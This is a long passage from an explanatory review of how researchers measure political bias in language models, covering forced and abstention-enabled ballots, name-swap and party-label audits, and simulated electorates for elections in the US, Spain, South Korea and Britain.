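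Models can also choose the neutral option regardless of the question. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to three sets of factual questions for which it was never the right answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, a small open model, chose it on 7.1% of the questions in one set and 13.0% in another. A small model trained with direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method, chose it on 86.5% and 67.8% of the same questions, and its accuracy fell by 49 and 33 percentage points. Larger models may be much less prone to this. Still, a researcher who finds that a model always abstains on ballots should check whether it also abstains on questions with obvious answers, and should vary the position of the neutral option. Marcuzzi and colleagues always put theirs last, so they can't separate the effect of its meaning from the effect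 of its position.

Abstention rates are a poor measure of bias for another reason. When Marcuzzi and colleagues ranked models by how often they abstained in comparisons, the order was essentially unrelated to the ranking by bias on two of the five tests, including BBQ. A model that nearly always abstains may suit a chatbot, where the user can receive no recommendation. A high abstention rate is less reassuring in software that must choose one of two options every time, because the model's preference among the remaining answers decides the outcome.

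### Candidate ballots with a way out

No known study has given models the same candidate ballot with and without an abstention option. The closest examples are the informal polls on Opper's website, where each model casts a single vote. In one of them, *If you could vote for the next us president*, all four models abstained from choosing between Gavin Newsom and JD Vance. They gave nearly the same explanation, that an AI has no citizenship, personal stake or political beliefs that would entitle it to vote.

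Opper's *Which party has your vote?* offered only the Democratic and Republican parties. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 chose the Democrats, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose the Republicans. Claude gave several paragraphs of reasons, including climate policy, healthcare and voting rights, and did not mention neutrality. The polls are only weak evidence that these models favor the Democrats but abstain when they can, because the polls used different versions of the models, asked about different things and collected nine votes in total. The six models in Opper's forced poll on Trump and Harris split evenly.

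One forced answer may mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro described its vote for the Democrats as a "structural placeholder", much as it had explained its vote for Trump over Harris. Both times it picked the first option on the list, so it may have chosen that option only because it came first.

Such a disclaimer does not prove that a choice is arbitrary, though. Marcuzzi and colleagues told their models to answer at random, but Llama 3.1 70B still showed a gap of 71.8 points between men and women when deciding who should receive a benefit. Newer models had smaller gaps, with Qwen3.6's at about five points or less on four of the five tests.

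A proper experiment would give the same models the same two names, with and without "neither", and put every option in every position. If most answers became neutral but the remaining votes kept roughly the same ratio between the candidates, the forced ballot would have measured a tendency that the model does not normally express. If the ratio became even or reversed, the original result would have depended on the absence of "neither". The main difficulty is the number of runs, because a model that abstains 98% of the time would need about 5,000 ballots to produce 100 votes. A model that always abstains would leave nothing to compare.

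## What a candidate's name adds to party and policy

Adding "neither" to a ballot can show how readily a model takes a side, but not why it prefers one name to the other. Biden and Trump differ in party, policies and personal conduct. They also differ in how much people have written about them, in what tone, and in who had won when the training data ended. A vote combines all of these influences, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to vary one and hold the others as steady as possible.

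| Possible influence on the vote | Comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|
| Party | Unnamed candidates with party labels, or invented candidates whose parties the researcher swaps |
| Policies | Two programmes without names, or the same programmes swapped between the politicians |
| Personal conduct | Two politicians from one party with similar policies but different records |
| Fame | A well-known politician and an obscure one from the same party |
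| Incumbency | Two invented candidates, one of whom already holds the office |
| Tone of the training text | Many politicians from one party, ranked by how favourably the training data describes them |
| Date at which training data ends | The same ballot for versions of a model with different end dates |
| Knowledge of who won | Past elections won by each side, and elections held after the training data ends |

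Researchers have made only some of these comparisons, and mostly with tasks other than voting.

### Party labels without names

The simplest way to test what a candidate's name adds is to remove it. Potter and colleagues ran two more elections with the 11 models from their Harris–Trump vote, one between an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican, and one between a Labour and a Conservative candidate in Britain. They report a strong overall lean to the left, so these models can favour the left without Trump's name on the ballot and in elections outside the US.

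It is harder to tell how much the names add. These models had already chosen Harris over Trump almost every time, so even a large effect of his name could hardly have changed the count. A model asked about "the Republican candidate" may also draw on many of its associations with Trump, because text from the years before 2024 very often mentions him alongside the Republican Party.

### Real names and invented ones

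In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. One sentence describes someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The label shouldn't depend on the name, but the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones to those of the right and far right.

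The researchers then had GPT-4 replace each politician's name with an invented one that fitted the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences largely disappeared. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and Russian and non-Western names scored lower. Because women were overrepresented among the left-wing politicians, gender accounted for a small part of the apparent lean to the left.

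Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. Their control, which uses invented names, supports the broader claim that the bias comes from what the models have learned about real people. An invented name removes the politician's party, but also their fame, scandals and press coverage. The experiment did not include an invented politician with a real party label, which would have helped to separate these factors.

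A larger audit suggests that the individual politician can matter far more than their political side. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested 984 politicians on 16 open-weight models. They generated about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks: judging sentiment, leadership, policy intent and misconduct. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the answer regardless of who was named. A politician's score measures how far the name moves the model towards the more favourable answer, in standard deviations from the average politician in the same sentence.

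Trump had the lowest score, −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63 and Marine Le Pen at −0.52. Biden scored +0.37 and the British left-winger Jeremy Corbyn +0.31. But politicians of the left and centre averaged only +0.040, and those of the right and far right −0.052. The gap between Biden and Trump is about 13 times the gap between the two groups. Some of this difference may arise because the averages include many politicians the models have little information about, and party could matter more among famous ones. Still, a ballot between Biden and Trump looks like a poor way to measure how a model treats Democrats and Republicans in general.

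The direction of the effect also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored worse than others on policy intent, where the possible labels included populism and lobbying, but slightly better on leadership. A ballot doesn't specify which of these qualities should count.

Instruction tuning reduced the average size of the name effect across politicians, countries and companies from 0.432 to 0.346, whereas it made votes more one-sided when Potter and colleagues gave ballots to base and tuned models. These results seem to conflict, but the tasks may explain the difference. A tuned model is better at following an instruction to judge the sentence it has been given. A ballot contains no evidence to judge, so the model has only the names to judge by.

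### The same proposal under another name

Sentences about a politician don't show how a model would treat that politician's proposals. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. Each model voted for or against the motion with no party named, then again with the motion attributed to each party in that parliament in turn. On the Spanish motions, models could also abstain.

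For each party, the researchers took the share of motions that the model supported with that party's label and subtracted the share it supported without a label. In a hypothetical example, a model that supported 60% of the motions without a label and 52% of the same motions with a party's label would have an index of −8% for that party.

The parties that most clearly lost support were on the right and far right, including the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party, and Spain's People's Party (PP) and Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Gains were smaller and followed ideology less closely.

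Some models reacted in the same direction to almost any party label. Mistral 7B became much less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, while Llama 2 7B and Falcon3 7B became more supportive of motions from every Spanish party. To measure bias against one party in such a model, a researcher should compare that party's index with the average for all parties, not with zero.

The models also voted most like left-wing parties when the motions carried no label. The content and the label therefore pushed the votes in the same direction, and a ballot naming two politicians with known programmes would combine the two effects. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the results may not hold for current models.

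Shifts of this kind may not all be biases. A short motion can be vague, and knowing who sponsored it helps indicate how the sponsor would apply it. Human legislators use that evidence too. If this fully explained the shifts, the label should matter less for precisely worded motions, but the researchers did not test this.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also compares prompts with and without a party cue, but the task is to predict how members of the European Parliament voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups, possibly just because the models have more information about those groups.

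In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) moved from parties to individual leaders before Spain's general election of November 29, 2026. They collected 1,075 posts on X by Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative PP, and Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox. They replaced the names of the leaders and their parties in the text with placeholders and showed every post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b judged the posts while playing hundreds of personas with different values. They coded rejection as −1, a neutral answer as 0 and support as +1.

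| Leader | Change in support when his name is added to any post | Average support for his own posts without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | −0.100 | 0.47 |
| Feijóo | −0.100 | 0.28 |
| Abascal | −0.191 | −0.35 |

Adding Sánchez's name to a post reduced support for it as much as adding Feijóo's did, and adding Abascal's reduced it nearly twice as much. The equal result for Sánchez and Feijóo depends partly on the mix of personas, since left-wing personas penalised Sánchez less and right-wing ones penalised Feijóo less. But centrist personas also treated the two almost identically.

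Each of the three names lowered support, which might be a reaction to these leaders or to politicians in general. Crediting posts to an invented politician would have helped distinguish these explanations. Yeste and colleagues asked the model about two invented names to confirm that it didn't recognise them, but they didn't credit any posts to those names.

The content of the posts seems to have mattered more than the name (see the last column of the table). That column exaggerates the difference, though, because the leaders wrote about different subjects. Corruption was the topic of 54% of Abascal's posts and 5% of Sánchez's. Without names, posts on corruption averaged −0.04 and all posts averaged 0.24. A post's author can also be evident without a name, as when the post is written on behalf of the government.

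Any test that swaps names can attach a text to someone unlikely to have written it. At least 46% of the posts were implausible under one or more of the three names. Support fell least when the name was the true author's and most when the name didn't fit the post, so some of the effect may be a reaction to the mismatch. The parliamentary tests have the same weakness whenever they credit a motion to a party that would never have proposed it.

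*Whose Side Are You On?*, the 2026 benchmark of 4,600 posts by politicians, tells the model which country a post comes from but does not compare results with and without the author's name. Two annotators reviewed 90 answers from cases where different prompts had produced conflicting stances, and found that 83 evaluated an action or policy and seven evaluated a person, group or country. This is limited evidence that models judge proposals rather than people, because a model can discuss a policy and still be influenced by who proposed it. A test with hidden names would be stronger evidence.

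### Traits, fame and dates

The most direct record of how models describe candidates' personal conduct comes from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November, asking them, among other things, to compare the candidates on traits such as trustworthiness or competence. The models most often linked Trump to "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and frequently linked Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". They rated all the candidates about equally on "weak". Because Biden's age had received extensive coverage, the researchers suspected a deliberate safeguard.

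These words describe character, so they are consistent with votes that depend partly on the person. But a model may call Trump divisive because journalists and pollsters often do, without preferring his opponent. The answers are also incomplete, since "Other" or "Unsure" often made up more than 40% of a model's responses, especially for words such as "ethical" and "incompetent", according to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the project.

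After Harris's formal nomination on August 5, Biden's scores fell on nearly every trait except "incompetent". His share of "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic" went mostly to Harris, but "competent" and "trustworthy" shifted towards Trump. Harris did not inherit all of these traits, which suggests that the models attached at least some of them to Biden himself rather than to the Democratic nominee. However, the researchers warn that the nomination may not have caused the changes.

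Even models without internet access changed their answers on particular dates. An update to GPT-4o explains one change in early October, but others have no known cause. Before September 3, a typical reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated that Harris was not the Democratic nominee, although she had been for weeks. Such a model's vote reflects text about her as vice president, written before most of the coverage of her own campaign.

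Trump's much longer record in the training data may also lead models to describe him more similarly. When Parikh and colleagues asked models to predict each candidate's favourability, many models' predictions for Harris differed from her polling by more than 20 to 30 percentage points. The errors for Trump were much smaller, and the models agreed more closely with one another. His score in the name-swapping audit shows that fame did not make the models favourable to him.

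A model's familiarity with a party doesn't follow the left–right scale. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measures how well models predict text from the groups in the European Parliament. Text from the two large traditional groups, one centre-left and one centre-right, was the most predictable. Text from smaller groups was less predictable, whether they belonged to the radical left, the centre or the far right. A model can predict a party's text well without preferring that party, but a ballot between the leader of a large party and the leader of a small one could mix the effects of familiarity and ideology.

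Yeste and colleagues found signs that the end date of the training data also matters. They compared the personas' ranking of the three Spanish leaders with monthly surveys of real voters. Up to June 2024, when the model's training data ends, the rankings matched in all 23 surveys for left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents. Since January 2025, the right-wing ranking has matched in only 4 of 20 surveys, because Abascal has caught up with Feijóo among those voters. The timing is consistent with the model having an outdated picture of the leaders, but only a test of models with different end dates could confirm this.

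None of these studies isolates incumbency or knowledge of who won.

### How the choice of opponents decides the result

A little algebra shows why a single pair of politicians can't reveal a lean towards a side. Let s be the log-odds that a model gives the left-wing candidate for being on the left, and let a and b be the personal appeal of the left-wing and right-wing candidates to the model. Apart from any order effect, the log-odds for the left-wing candidate are then

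c = s + a − b

A ballot measures only c. Suppose a model has no preference between the sides (s = 0), but one right-wing politician has a personal appeal of −2. At a temperature of 1, that politician would lose to an opponent with an appeal of 0 by about 88 votes to 12. A different right-wing politician with an appeal of 0 would tie with the same opponent.

Ricciuti used one pair of candidates per country in his European ballots, and the pairs test different preferences. Scholz and Merz led moderate parties that formed a government together in 2025. Mélenchon and Le Pen are both far from the centre, so a model that favours moderation has no obvious candidate in the French ballot. In Spain, Sweden and the Czech Republic, the ballot paired a mainstream social democrat with a far-right leader, so a vote for the social democrat could reflect a left-wing bias or a bias against radical parties.

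Three of the four models chose Sánchez over Abascal almost every time, but the vote might have been closer with Feijóo on the ballot instead. Yeste and colleagues found that Abascal's name counted against a candidate much more than Feijóo's did, and that Feijóo's counted against a candidate no more than Sánchez's. They also cite an earlier study of 14 models that found markedly negative sentiment towards Abascal and moderate sentiment towards Feijóo.

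However, aversion to the far right can't explain all of Ricciuti's results. Scholz beat Merz by 374 votes to 11 across the four models, and Romania's Social Democrat, Marcel Ciolacu, easily beat a mainstream liberal conservative. None of the ten pairs matches a radical left-wing politician against a moderate conservative, a contest that would help distinguish a lean to the left from a lean to the centre.

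Incumbency is another possible explanation. Scholz, Sánchez and Ciolacu were all heads of government when Ricciuti published his results in March 2025. So was Giorgia Meloni, and the right received 149 of the 400 votes for Italy, its highest count in any country. One country is too little evidence for an incumbency effect, and GPT-4o never chose Meloni, but incumbency and ideology can easily overlap in a set of only ten pairs.

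A better design would use several politicians from each side and pair each with every opponent. The difference in log-odds between a Scholz–Merz ballot and one between Scholz and a far-right German leader would then measure only how the model treats the two right-wing politicians, since Scholz represents the left on both. Even this design can't fully separate s from the personal effects. If every right-wing politician's personal appeal were one point lower, the results would look the same as if s were one point higher. With enough politicians of similar fame and office on each side, the average difference in appeal between the sides is arguably what a lean towards a side means.

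Potter and colleagues replaced only the Democrat on their ballot, and Biden and Harris may be close substitutes for a model. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) found that models' sentiment answers for the two had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. A more informative test would keep Harris on the ballot and replace Trump with another well-known Republican. If the votes stayed nearly unanimous, they would be much better evidence of a lean towards Democrats. A close result would mean that the original landslide was largely due to Trump.

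## Simulated voters and the model's own lean

Researchers can add up the votes of thousands of simulated personas and compare the total with a real election, but no outside record can confirm a model's own vote. If the simulated voters give the Democrats ten points too many, the model itself may prefer Democrats, but the error could also have several other causes. A model with a strong preference can also still get the total right.

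### How to simulate an electorate

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method, which they called silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They started with real participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory with details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each backstory followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name as the next words, and averaged the results over all participants.

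The backstories came from a survey because people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. The survey determines how many voters of each kind there are, so the model only has to predict how each kind votes.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey participants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Romney) | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 points |
| 2016 (Trump) | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 points |
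| 2020 (Trump) | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 points |

These errors are poor evidence of GPT-3's own preference. They favoured Democrats in the first two elections and Republicans in the third, even though the same model, whose training text ended in 2019, produced all three results.

GPT-3's vote matched the participant's in 85% to 89% of cases. This was fairly easy because the backstories usually included the person's party. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party, for whom guessing would match about 50%. A model's own lean can affect the vote most when the backstory contains little about politics, which is also when the simulation is least accurate.

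### Four sources of error

Suppose that group g makes up a share w of the simulated voters, and that the model casts a share p of that group's votes for the left. Then

simulated left share = sum over all groups of w × p

The total can be wrong because w is wrong, for instance if the personas include too many graduates or people who never vote. The other three sources of error change p. The model's own lean shifts every group in the same direction. Stereotyping exaggerates the differences between groups, so a group that modestly prefers one party votes for it almost unanimously. Outdated knowledge can shift the votes in any direction, depending on what has changed since the training data ended.

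Stereotyping makes left-wing groups more left-wing and right-wing groups more right-wing, but these shifts don't always cancel out and can move the total a long way. In an invented electorate, 60% of voters live in the countryside, where the left gets 45% of the vote, and 40% live in the city, where it gets 70%. The left wins with 55% overall. The table shows what happens if a model exaggerates these preferences by multiplying each group's log-odds by the same number.

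| Exaggeration | Left share, countryside | Left share, city | Left share, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% | 55% |
| Log-odds × 3 | 35% | 93% | 58% |
| Log-odds × 10 | 12% | over 99% | 47% |
| Always the group's likelier vote | 0% | 100% | 40% |

This rule treats left and right alike, but mild exaggeration raises the left's total by three points, and extreme exaggeration lowers it by 15 points and makes the left lose the election. A researcher can cause the same distortion by lowering the temperature. If a model votes with a single token, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, and a temperature of 0 produces the last row.

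A small lean in the model can produce the same total as stereotyping. Adding 0.14 to the log-odds of a left vote in both groups also raises the left's total to 58%, but with 48% in the countryside and 73% in the city. Only the results for each group can distinguish the two explanations.

Recent survey simulations suggest that the exaggeration is often large. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models received each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one, and simulated members of the same party answered too much alike. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation among simulated Americans. For confidence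 in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%.

The way researchers write personas may be partly responsible for political bias in voting simulations. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, found that the instructions in a persona, not just its demographic labels, were the main cause of polarised results.

A total can also differ from the real vote because the model was given a task other than predicting it. Atkinson and Saproza had Gemini recommend parties to German voters by matching them on three issues. Gemini chose the far-right AfD for 29% of them, although just under 15% had voted for the party, and the far-left Die Linke for under 2%. The researchers warn that the gap from the actual vote may simply reflect this design.

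### The 2024 American election

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, tested how much the simulation method changes the error. They used synthetic people built from census and commercial data, each with attributes such as age, occupation, income and place of residence. The model could answer Democratic, Republican or no preference, and the researchers excluded "no preference" answers from the vote shares.

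They compared three versions of the simulation. The first gave the model only the person's details and the year. The second added the parties' agendas and the candidates' biographies. The third had the model first place the person on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, then vote with that label added to the profile.

The table shows the average error in the Republican share, in percentage points, weighted by each state's electoral votes. A negative number means too few Republican votes. The 2024 figures cover 11 competitive states, and the models' training data ended before the election.

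| Simulation | Personal details only | With agendas and biographies | With inferred ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2020 | −22.8 | −15.0 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | −21.4 | −26.0 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | −20.0 | −10.2 | −5.4 |

The simple versions were heavily skewed towards the Democrats, and the extra step removed most of the error. Yu and colleagues attribute the skew to political bias in the training data. This is plausible, since a bare profile often doesn't settle how someone would vote, and the model's own tendencies could influence the answer. But all three versions used GPT-4o, and the error shrank from 21 points to three, so it can't be a direct measure of the model's preference. The third version's error also varied by model, at −9.5 points for Qwen 72B and −14.6 for DeepSeek-V3.

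The near-perfect total for 2020 also hides large errors within groups. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's simulated voters with a Pew Research Center study of how Americans voted. The next table gives Biden's lead over Trump in percentage points.

| Group | Personal details only | With agendas and biographies | With inferred ideology | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 88 | 86 | 46 | 11 |
| Men | 8 | −20 | −48 | −2 |
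| Difference | 79 | 106 | 93 | 13 |

Adding ideology moved both sexes towards Trump and corrected the overall skew, but it didn't correct the stereotypes of how men and women vote. The simulated gap between the sexes was about seven times too large, even wider than in the simplest version. The total came out right largely because the simulation had too many women voting for Biden and too many men voting for Trump, and these errors offset each other.

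Ideology also predicted the simulated votes too strongly. In the real survey data, each step to the right on a seven-point ideology scale multiplied the odds of a Republican vote by about 4.6, judging by Yu and colleagues' regression coefficient. In GPT-4o's 2024 simulation, each step multiplied the odds by about 140.

The simple versions overstated support for the Republican in one election and for the Democrat in another. When GPT-4o voted as participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies, the first version gave Trump 63.3% and the second 66.4%, although only 47.7% of the participants had voted for him. For the 2020 participants, the two versions gave him 30.1% and 10.0%, although 41.2% had voted for him. Both times, the errors favoured the actual winner, so GPT-4o may have been recalling the result, but two elections are too few to rule out coincidence.

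*FlockVote* simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states in 2024, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Each voter profile had eight details, including religion and industry, and the prompt described both candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. The model answered in probabilities, so the totals keep some of the uncertainty that a forced pick would remove. The simulation picked the correct winner in every state except Nevada, where it had Harris ahead by 0.17 points.

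Predicting the winner is a weak test, because the predicted winner can become correct while the predicted vote share becomes less accurate. The researchers decided to include education after a trial on the 2020 election, in which it corrected the predicted winner in Wisconsin. But the error in Wisconsin's Republican share grew from 0.6 to 1.35 points, and the predicted share also became less accurate in four of the other five states.

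The success also depended on the version of Qwen-Max. Given the same description of the candidates, the April 2024 version had Trump ahead in Georgia by 49.6% to 39.5%, and the September version had Harris ahead by 51.4% to 35.3%. *FlockVote* calls the choice of the April version "fortuitous" and critical to the result.

The description mattered about as much. Across eight versions that the researchers considered neutral, the Democratic share in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. The versions seem to have differed in detail as well as phrasing, so some of this variation may be a reasonable response to different information. A change caused by the order of the names in the reply format is harder to defend. One simulated woman over 75 had a 50% chance of voting for Harris and 30% for Trump when the format listed Trump first. When it listed Harris first, the numbers swapped.

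Her profile also shows how a set of personas can be unrepresentative even if each detail is as common among them as in the census. *FlockVote* drew most details independently, and it gave this woman a job in production or transport but placed her in public administration, a combination that is rare in real electorates.

Comparing *FlockVote* with the candidate ballots gives the clearest evidence that a model's simulated votes differ from its own. When Potter and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for their own votes, each chose Harris all 100 times. In *FlockVote*, the Pennsylvania voters simulated by Claude favoured Trump by 52.1% to 20.3%, and those simulated by GPT-4o favoured him by 38.5% to 34.7%. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, and describing the candidates differently could have changed these figures.

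### Predicting how popular Harris and Trump were

A researcher can also ask a model directly what the public thinks, without using personas. Parikh and colleagues asked nine model configurations, some with internet access, to predict the candidates' favourability, then compared the predictions with five polls by major organisations.

All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability. Their median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Predictions for Trump were typically off by 5 to 10 points, too low compared with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls and too high compared with the other three. Internet access did not consistently improve the predictions.

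The prompts contained no personas, so these errors can't come from exaggerated portrayals of groups or a poor sample of voters. A lean towards Democrats could explain the overestimate for Harris, but it should also have made the models underestimate Trump, which they did against only two of the five polls. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less text about Harris, and they stress that the predictions measure beliefs about the public, not the models' own preferences.

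The comparison is also imperfect because the models predicted exit polls, which cover people who voted, while the benchmarks were earlier polls, three of which surveyed all adults. That difference could plausibly account for a few points, but not for a prediction of 80% when the polls were nearly even.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have checked at least two more recent simulations against official results. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated six South Korean elections from 2017 to 2025 with 5,000 voters each. Four models voted as the same personas, which combined census data with political orientations from a survey.

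In the 2025 presidential election, the progressive Lee Jae-myung won 49.4% of the vote, the conservative Kim Moon-soo 41.2% and a third candidate 8.3%. The main simulation left out the third candidate. Kang compares its two-way results with the official shares, and this mismatch inflates some of the errors. The last row below therefore rescales the two leading candidates' real shares to add up to 100%.

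| Model | Lee | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Official result, two candidates only | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Three models erred towards the progressive and one towards the conservative. All the models simulated the same personas, so the personas can't explain the 31-point spread between models. The models may have different leans, but they may also differ in what they knew or how they stereotyped voters. EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, did not overstate conservative support in every election. In the 2017 election, 91% of its simulated moderate voters chose the progressive candidate.

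Kang also tried a simple prompt that gave only demographic details and asked the model to vote as that person. Across five elections and two models, an average of 82% of the voters he had classed as moderates chose the progressive candidate. In the 2022 election, which a conservative won, the figure was 98% for Qwen and 86% for EXAONE, so the models were not just recalling the winner. This looks more like a political lean than most simulation errors do, but it was unstable. In the 2024 election, only 2% of Qwen's moderates chose the progressive side.

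A much longer prompt reduced the average to 59% and the average error in vote shares from 36.8 to 7.1 points. It described moderates as people who had voted for both sides and compared candidates evenly. The improvement shows that the models could follow this description of balanced voters, but it doesn't show that their own tendencies had disappeared.

The way a simulation describes a race can easily produce what looks like a political lean, as it did for the 2017 election. The progressive Moon Jae-in won with 41.1%, but Qwen's simulated voters gave him 71.3%. They gave the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9%, although he had won 21.4%. Kang then listed Ahn first, described his promises as fully as those of the two main candidates and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8% and Moon's fell to 52.7%, so more than half of Moon's excess over his actual share had come from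 the scenario. Kang knew the result when he rewrote the scenario, but he used only information that was public before the vote.

Some of Kang's simulations made groups too similar, the opposite of stereotyping. In the 2022 exit poll, the conservative candidate did 24.9 points better among men in their twenties than among women of that age. The two most accurate models produced a gap of only 6 to 7 points. They also underestimated support for the Democrats in their south-western strongholds and for the conservatives in the south-east.

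At least some of this flattening probably came from the personas. Kang reassigned voters so that about 48% nationwide would be moderate, in line with Gallup Korea polls. This reduced the share of progressives in the south-western Jeolla region from 56% in the original survey to 36%. Almost all the simulated voters also voted, while real turnout in the parliamentary elections was about two-thirds. When Kang weighted the votes by each age group's turnout, the error fell in five of the eight runs he reports for those elections, but by less than one point each time.

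*Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026), a Substack newsletter post, tried the method on a British parliamentary seat in June 2026. Four models each voted as 42,265 local people, described by age, gender, ethnicity and household deprivation. The models also received a page about the election and a list of the 14 candidates in random order. The simulated results appeared after voting ended but before the official count, so the models could not have known the outcome.

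GPT-5.4 mini correctly predicted a win for Labour's Andy Burnham and came close to his lead of about 9,000 votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all produced a landslide for the right-wing party Reform UK. The models' inputs explain these landslides more simply than a strong preference for Reform would. The page they received summarised national polls and recent local elections, in which Reform had done well, and the personas didn't include how people had voted before.

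Outdated knowledge probably also played a part. Restore Britain, another right-wing party, came third in the real election but received hardly any simulated votes, even though it was on the list of candidates. It had existed only since February 2026, so the models had probably seen little or nothing about it in training.

### Voting as an intelligent or an ignorant person

Polls can measure the traits of the personas in these simulations, but they provide no benchmark for Ricciuti's two personas, one intelligent and one "very stupid and ignorant." He had the models repeat his ten European ballots as each of them. The paper's text introduces the stupid persona as Person-1, but the printed prompts and the results use that label for the intelligent one. The prompts fit his conclusions, so the mistake is probably in the sentence that introduces the persona.

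The table combines answers from all ten countries, with 1,000 per model and persona. Each cell gives votes for the left, votes for the right and refusals.

| Model | No persona | Intelligent persona | Stupid persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 499–11–490 | 272–20–708 | 137–56–807 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 734–86–180 | 642–135–223 | 160–813–27 |
| Mistral Large | 707–293–0 | 796–203–1 | 347–652–1 |
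| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 822–178–0 | 927–73–0 | 253–747–0 |

On the German ballot, Claude voted 96 times for Olaf Scholz and 3 times for Friedrich Merz without a persona. With the persona of a stupid person, it voted 16 times for Scholz and 82 times for Merz. The intelligent persona changed most results much less, though it moved Mistral and Gemini somewhat further left. With that persona, Gemini went from an even split on the Dutch ballot to 100 to 0 for the left.

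Any persona might change a model's votes, simply because the model is playing a human character. The two persona prompts differ only in their adjectives, so comparing them avoids this problem. Claude, Mistral and Gemini clearly associated the stupid persona with the right. GPT-4o refused too often to support a firm conclusion, although the right's share of the votes it did cast rose from 7% to 29%.

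Ricciuti suggests that the models may associate right-wing voters with lower intelligence and less knowledge. The association could have some basis in real voting patterns, because the word "ignorant" may lead a model to simulate someone with little education. In the Pew figures that Yu and colleagues used, Americans with no more than a high school education favoured Trump by 15 points in 2020, and those with postgraduate degrees favoured Biden by 35. But these figures are American, and the gap is much smaller than Claude's near-reversal in Germany. If education is the source of the association, the models heavily exaggerated the real pattern.

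Such a stereotype need not match the model's own preference. The persona could still reveal that preference indirectly if the model took "stupid" as an instruction to choose badly and picked the candidate it rated lower, but Claude's Italian results count against this. Without a persona, Claude favoured the right-wing Giorgia Meloni by 70 votes to 21. With the stupid persona, her support rose to 98 votes, whereas this explanation predicts a fall. This is only one contest, however, and the other models may have interpreted the instruction differently.

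The stereotype also varied widely between countries. When simulating a stupid person, Gemini still gave Spain's Pedro Sánchez 97 of 100 votes, and both Gemini and Claude favoured the left-wing candidate in Romania by about 70 to 30. The models may therefore associate ignorance with particular politicians as well as with a political side.

GPT-4o refused more often with either persona. On the Dutch ballot, its refusals rose from 39 without a persona to 96 as an intelligent person and 99 as a stupid one. Claude refused less often with either persona on the French ballot. Its refusals fell from 94 without a persona to eight as a stupid person, and it cast the other 92 votes for Marine Le Pen. All six votes it cast without a persona went to Jean-Luc Mélenchon, as did all 16 it cast as an intelligent person, so the Le Pen votes can't be how it would have voted without a persona if it hadn't refused.

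## How the presumed asker changes the answer

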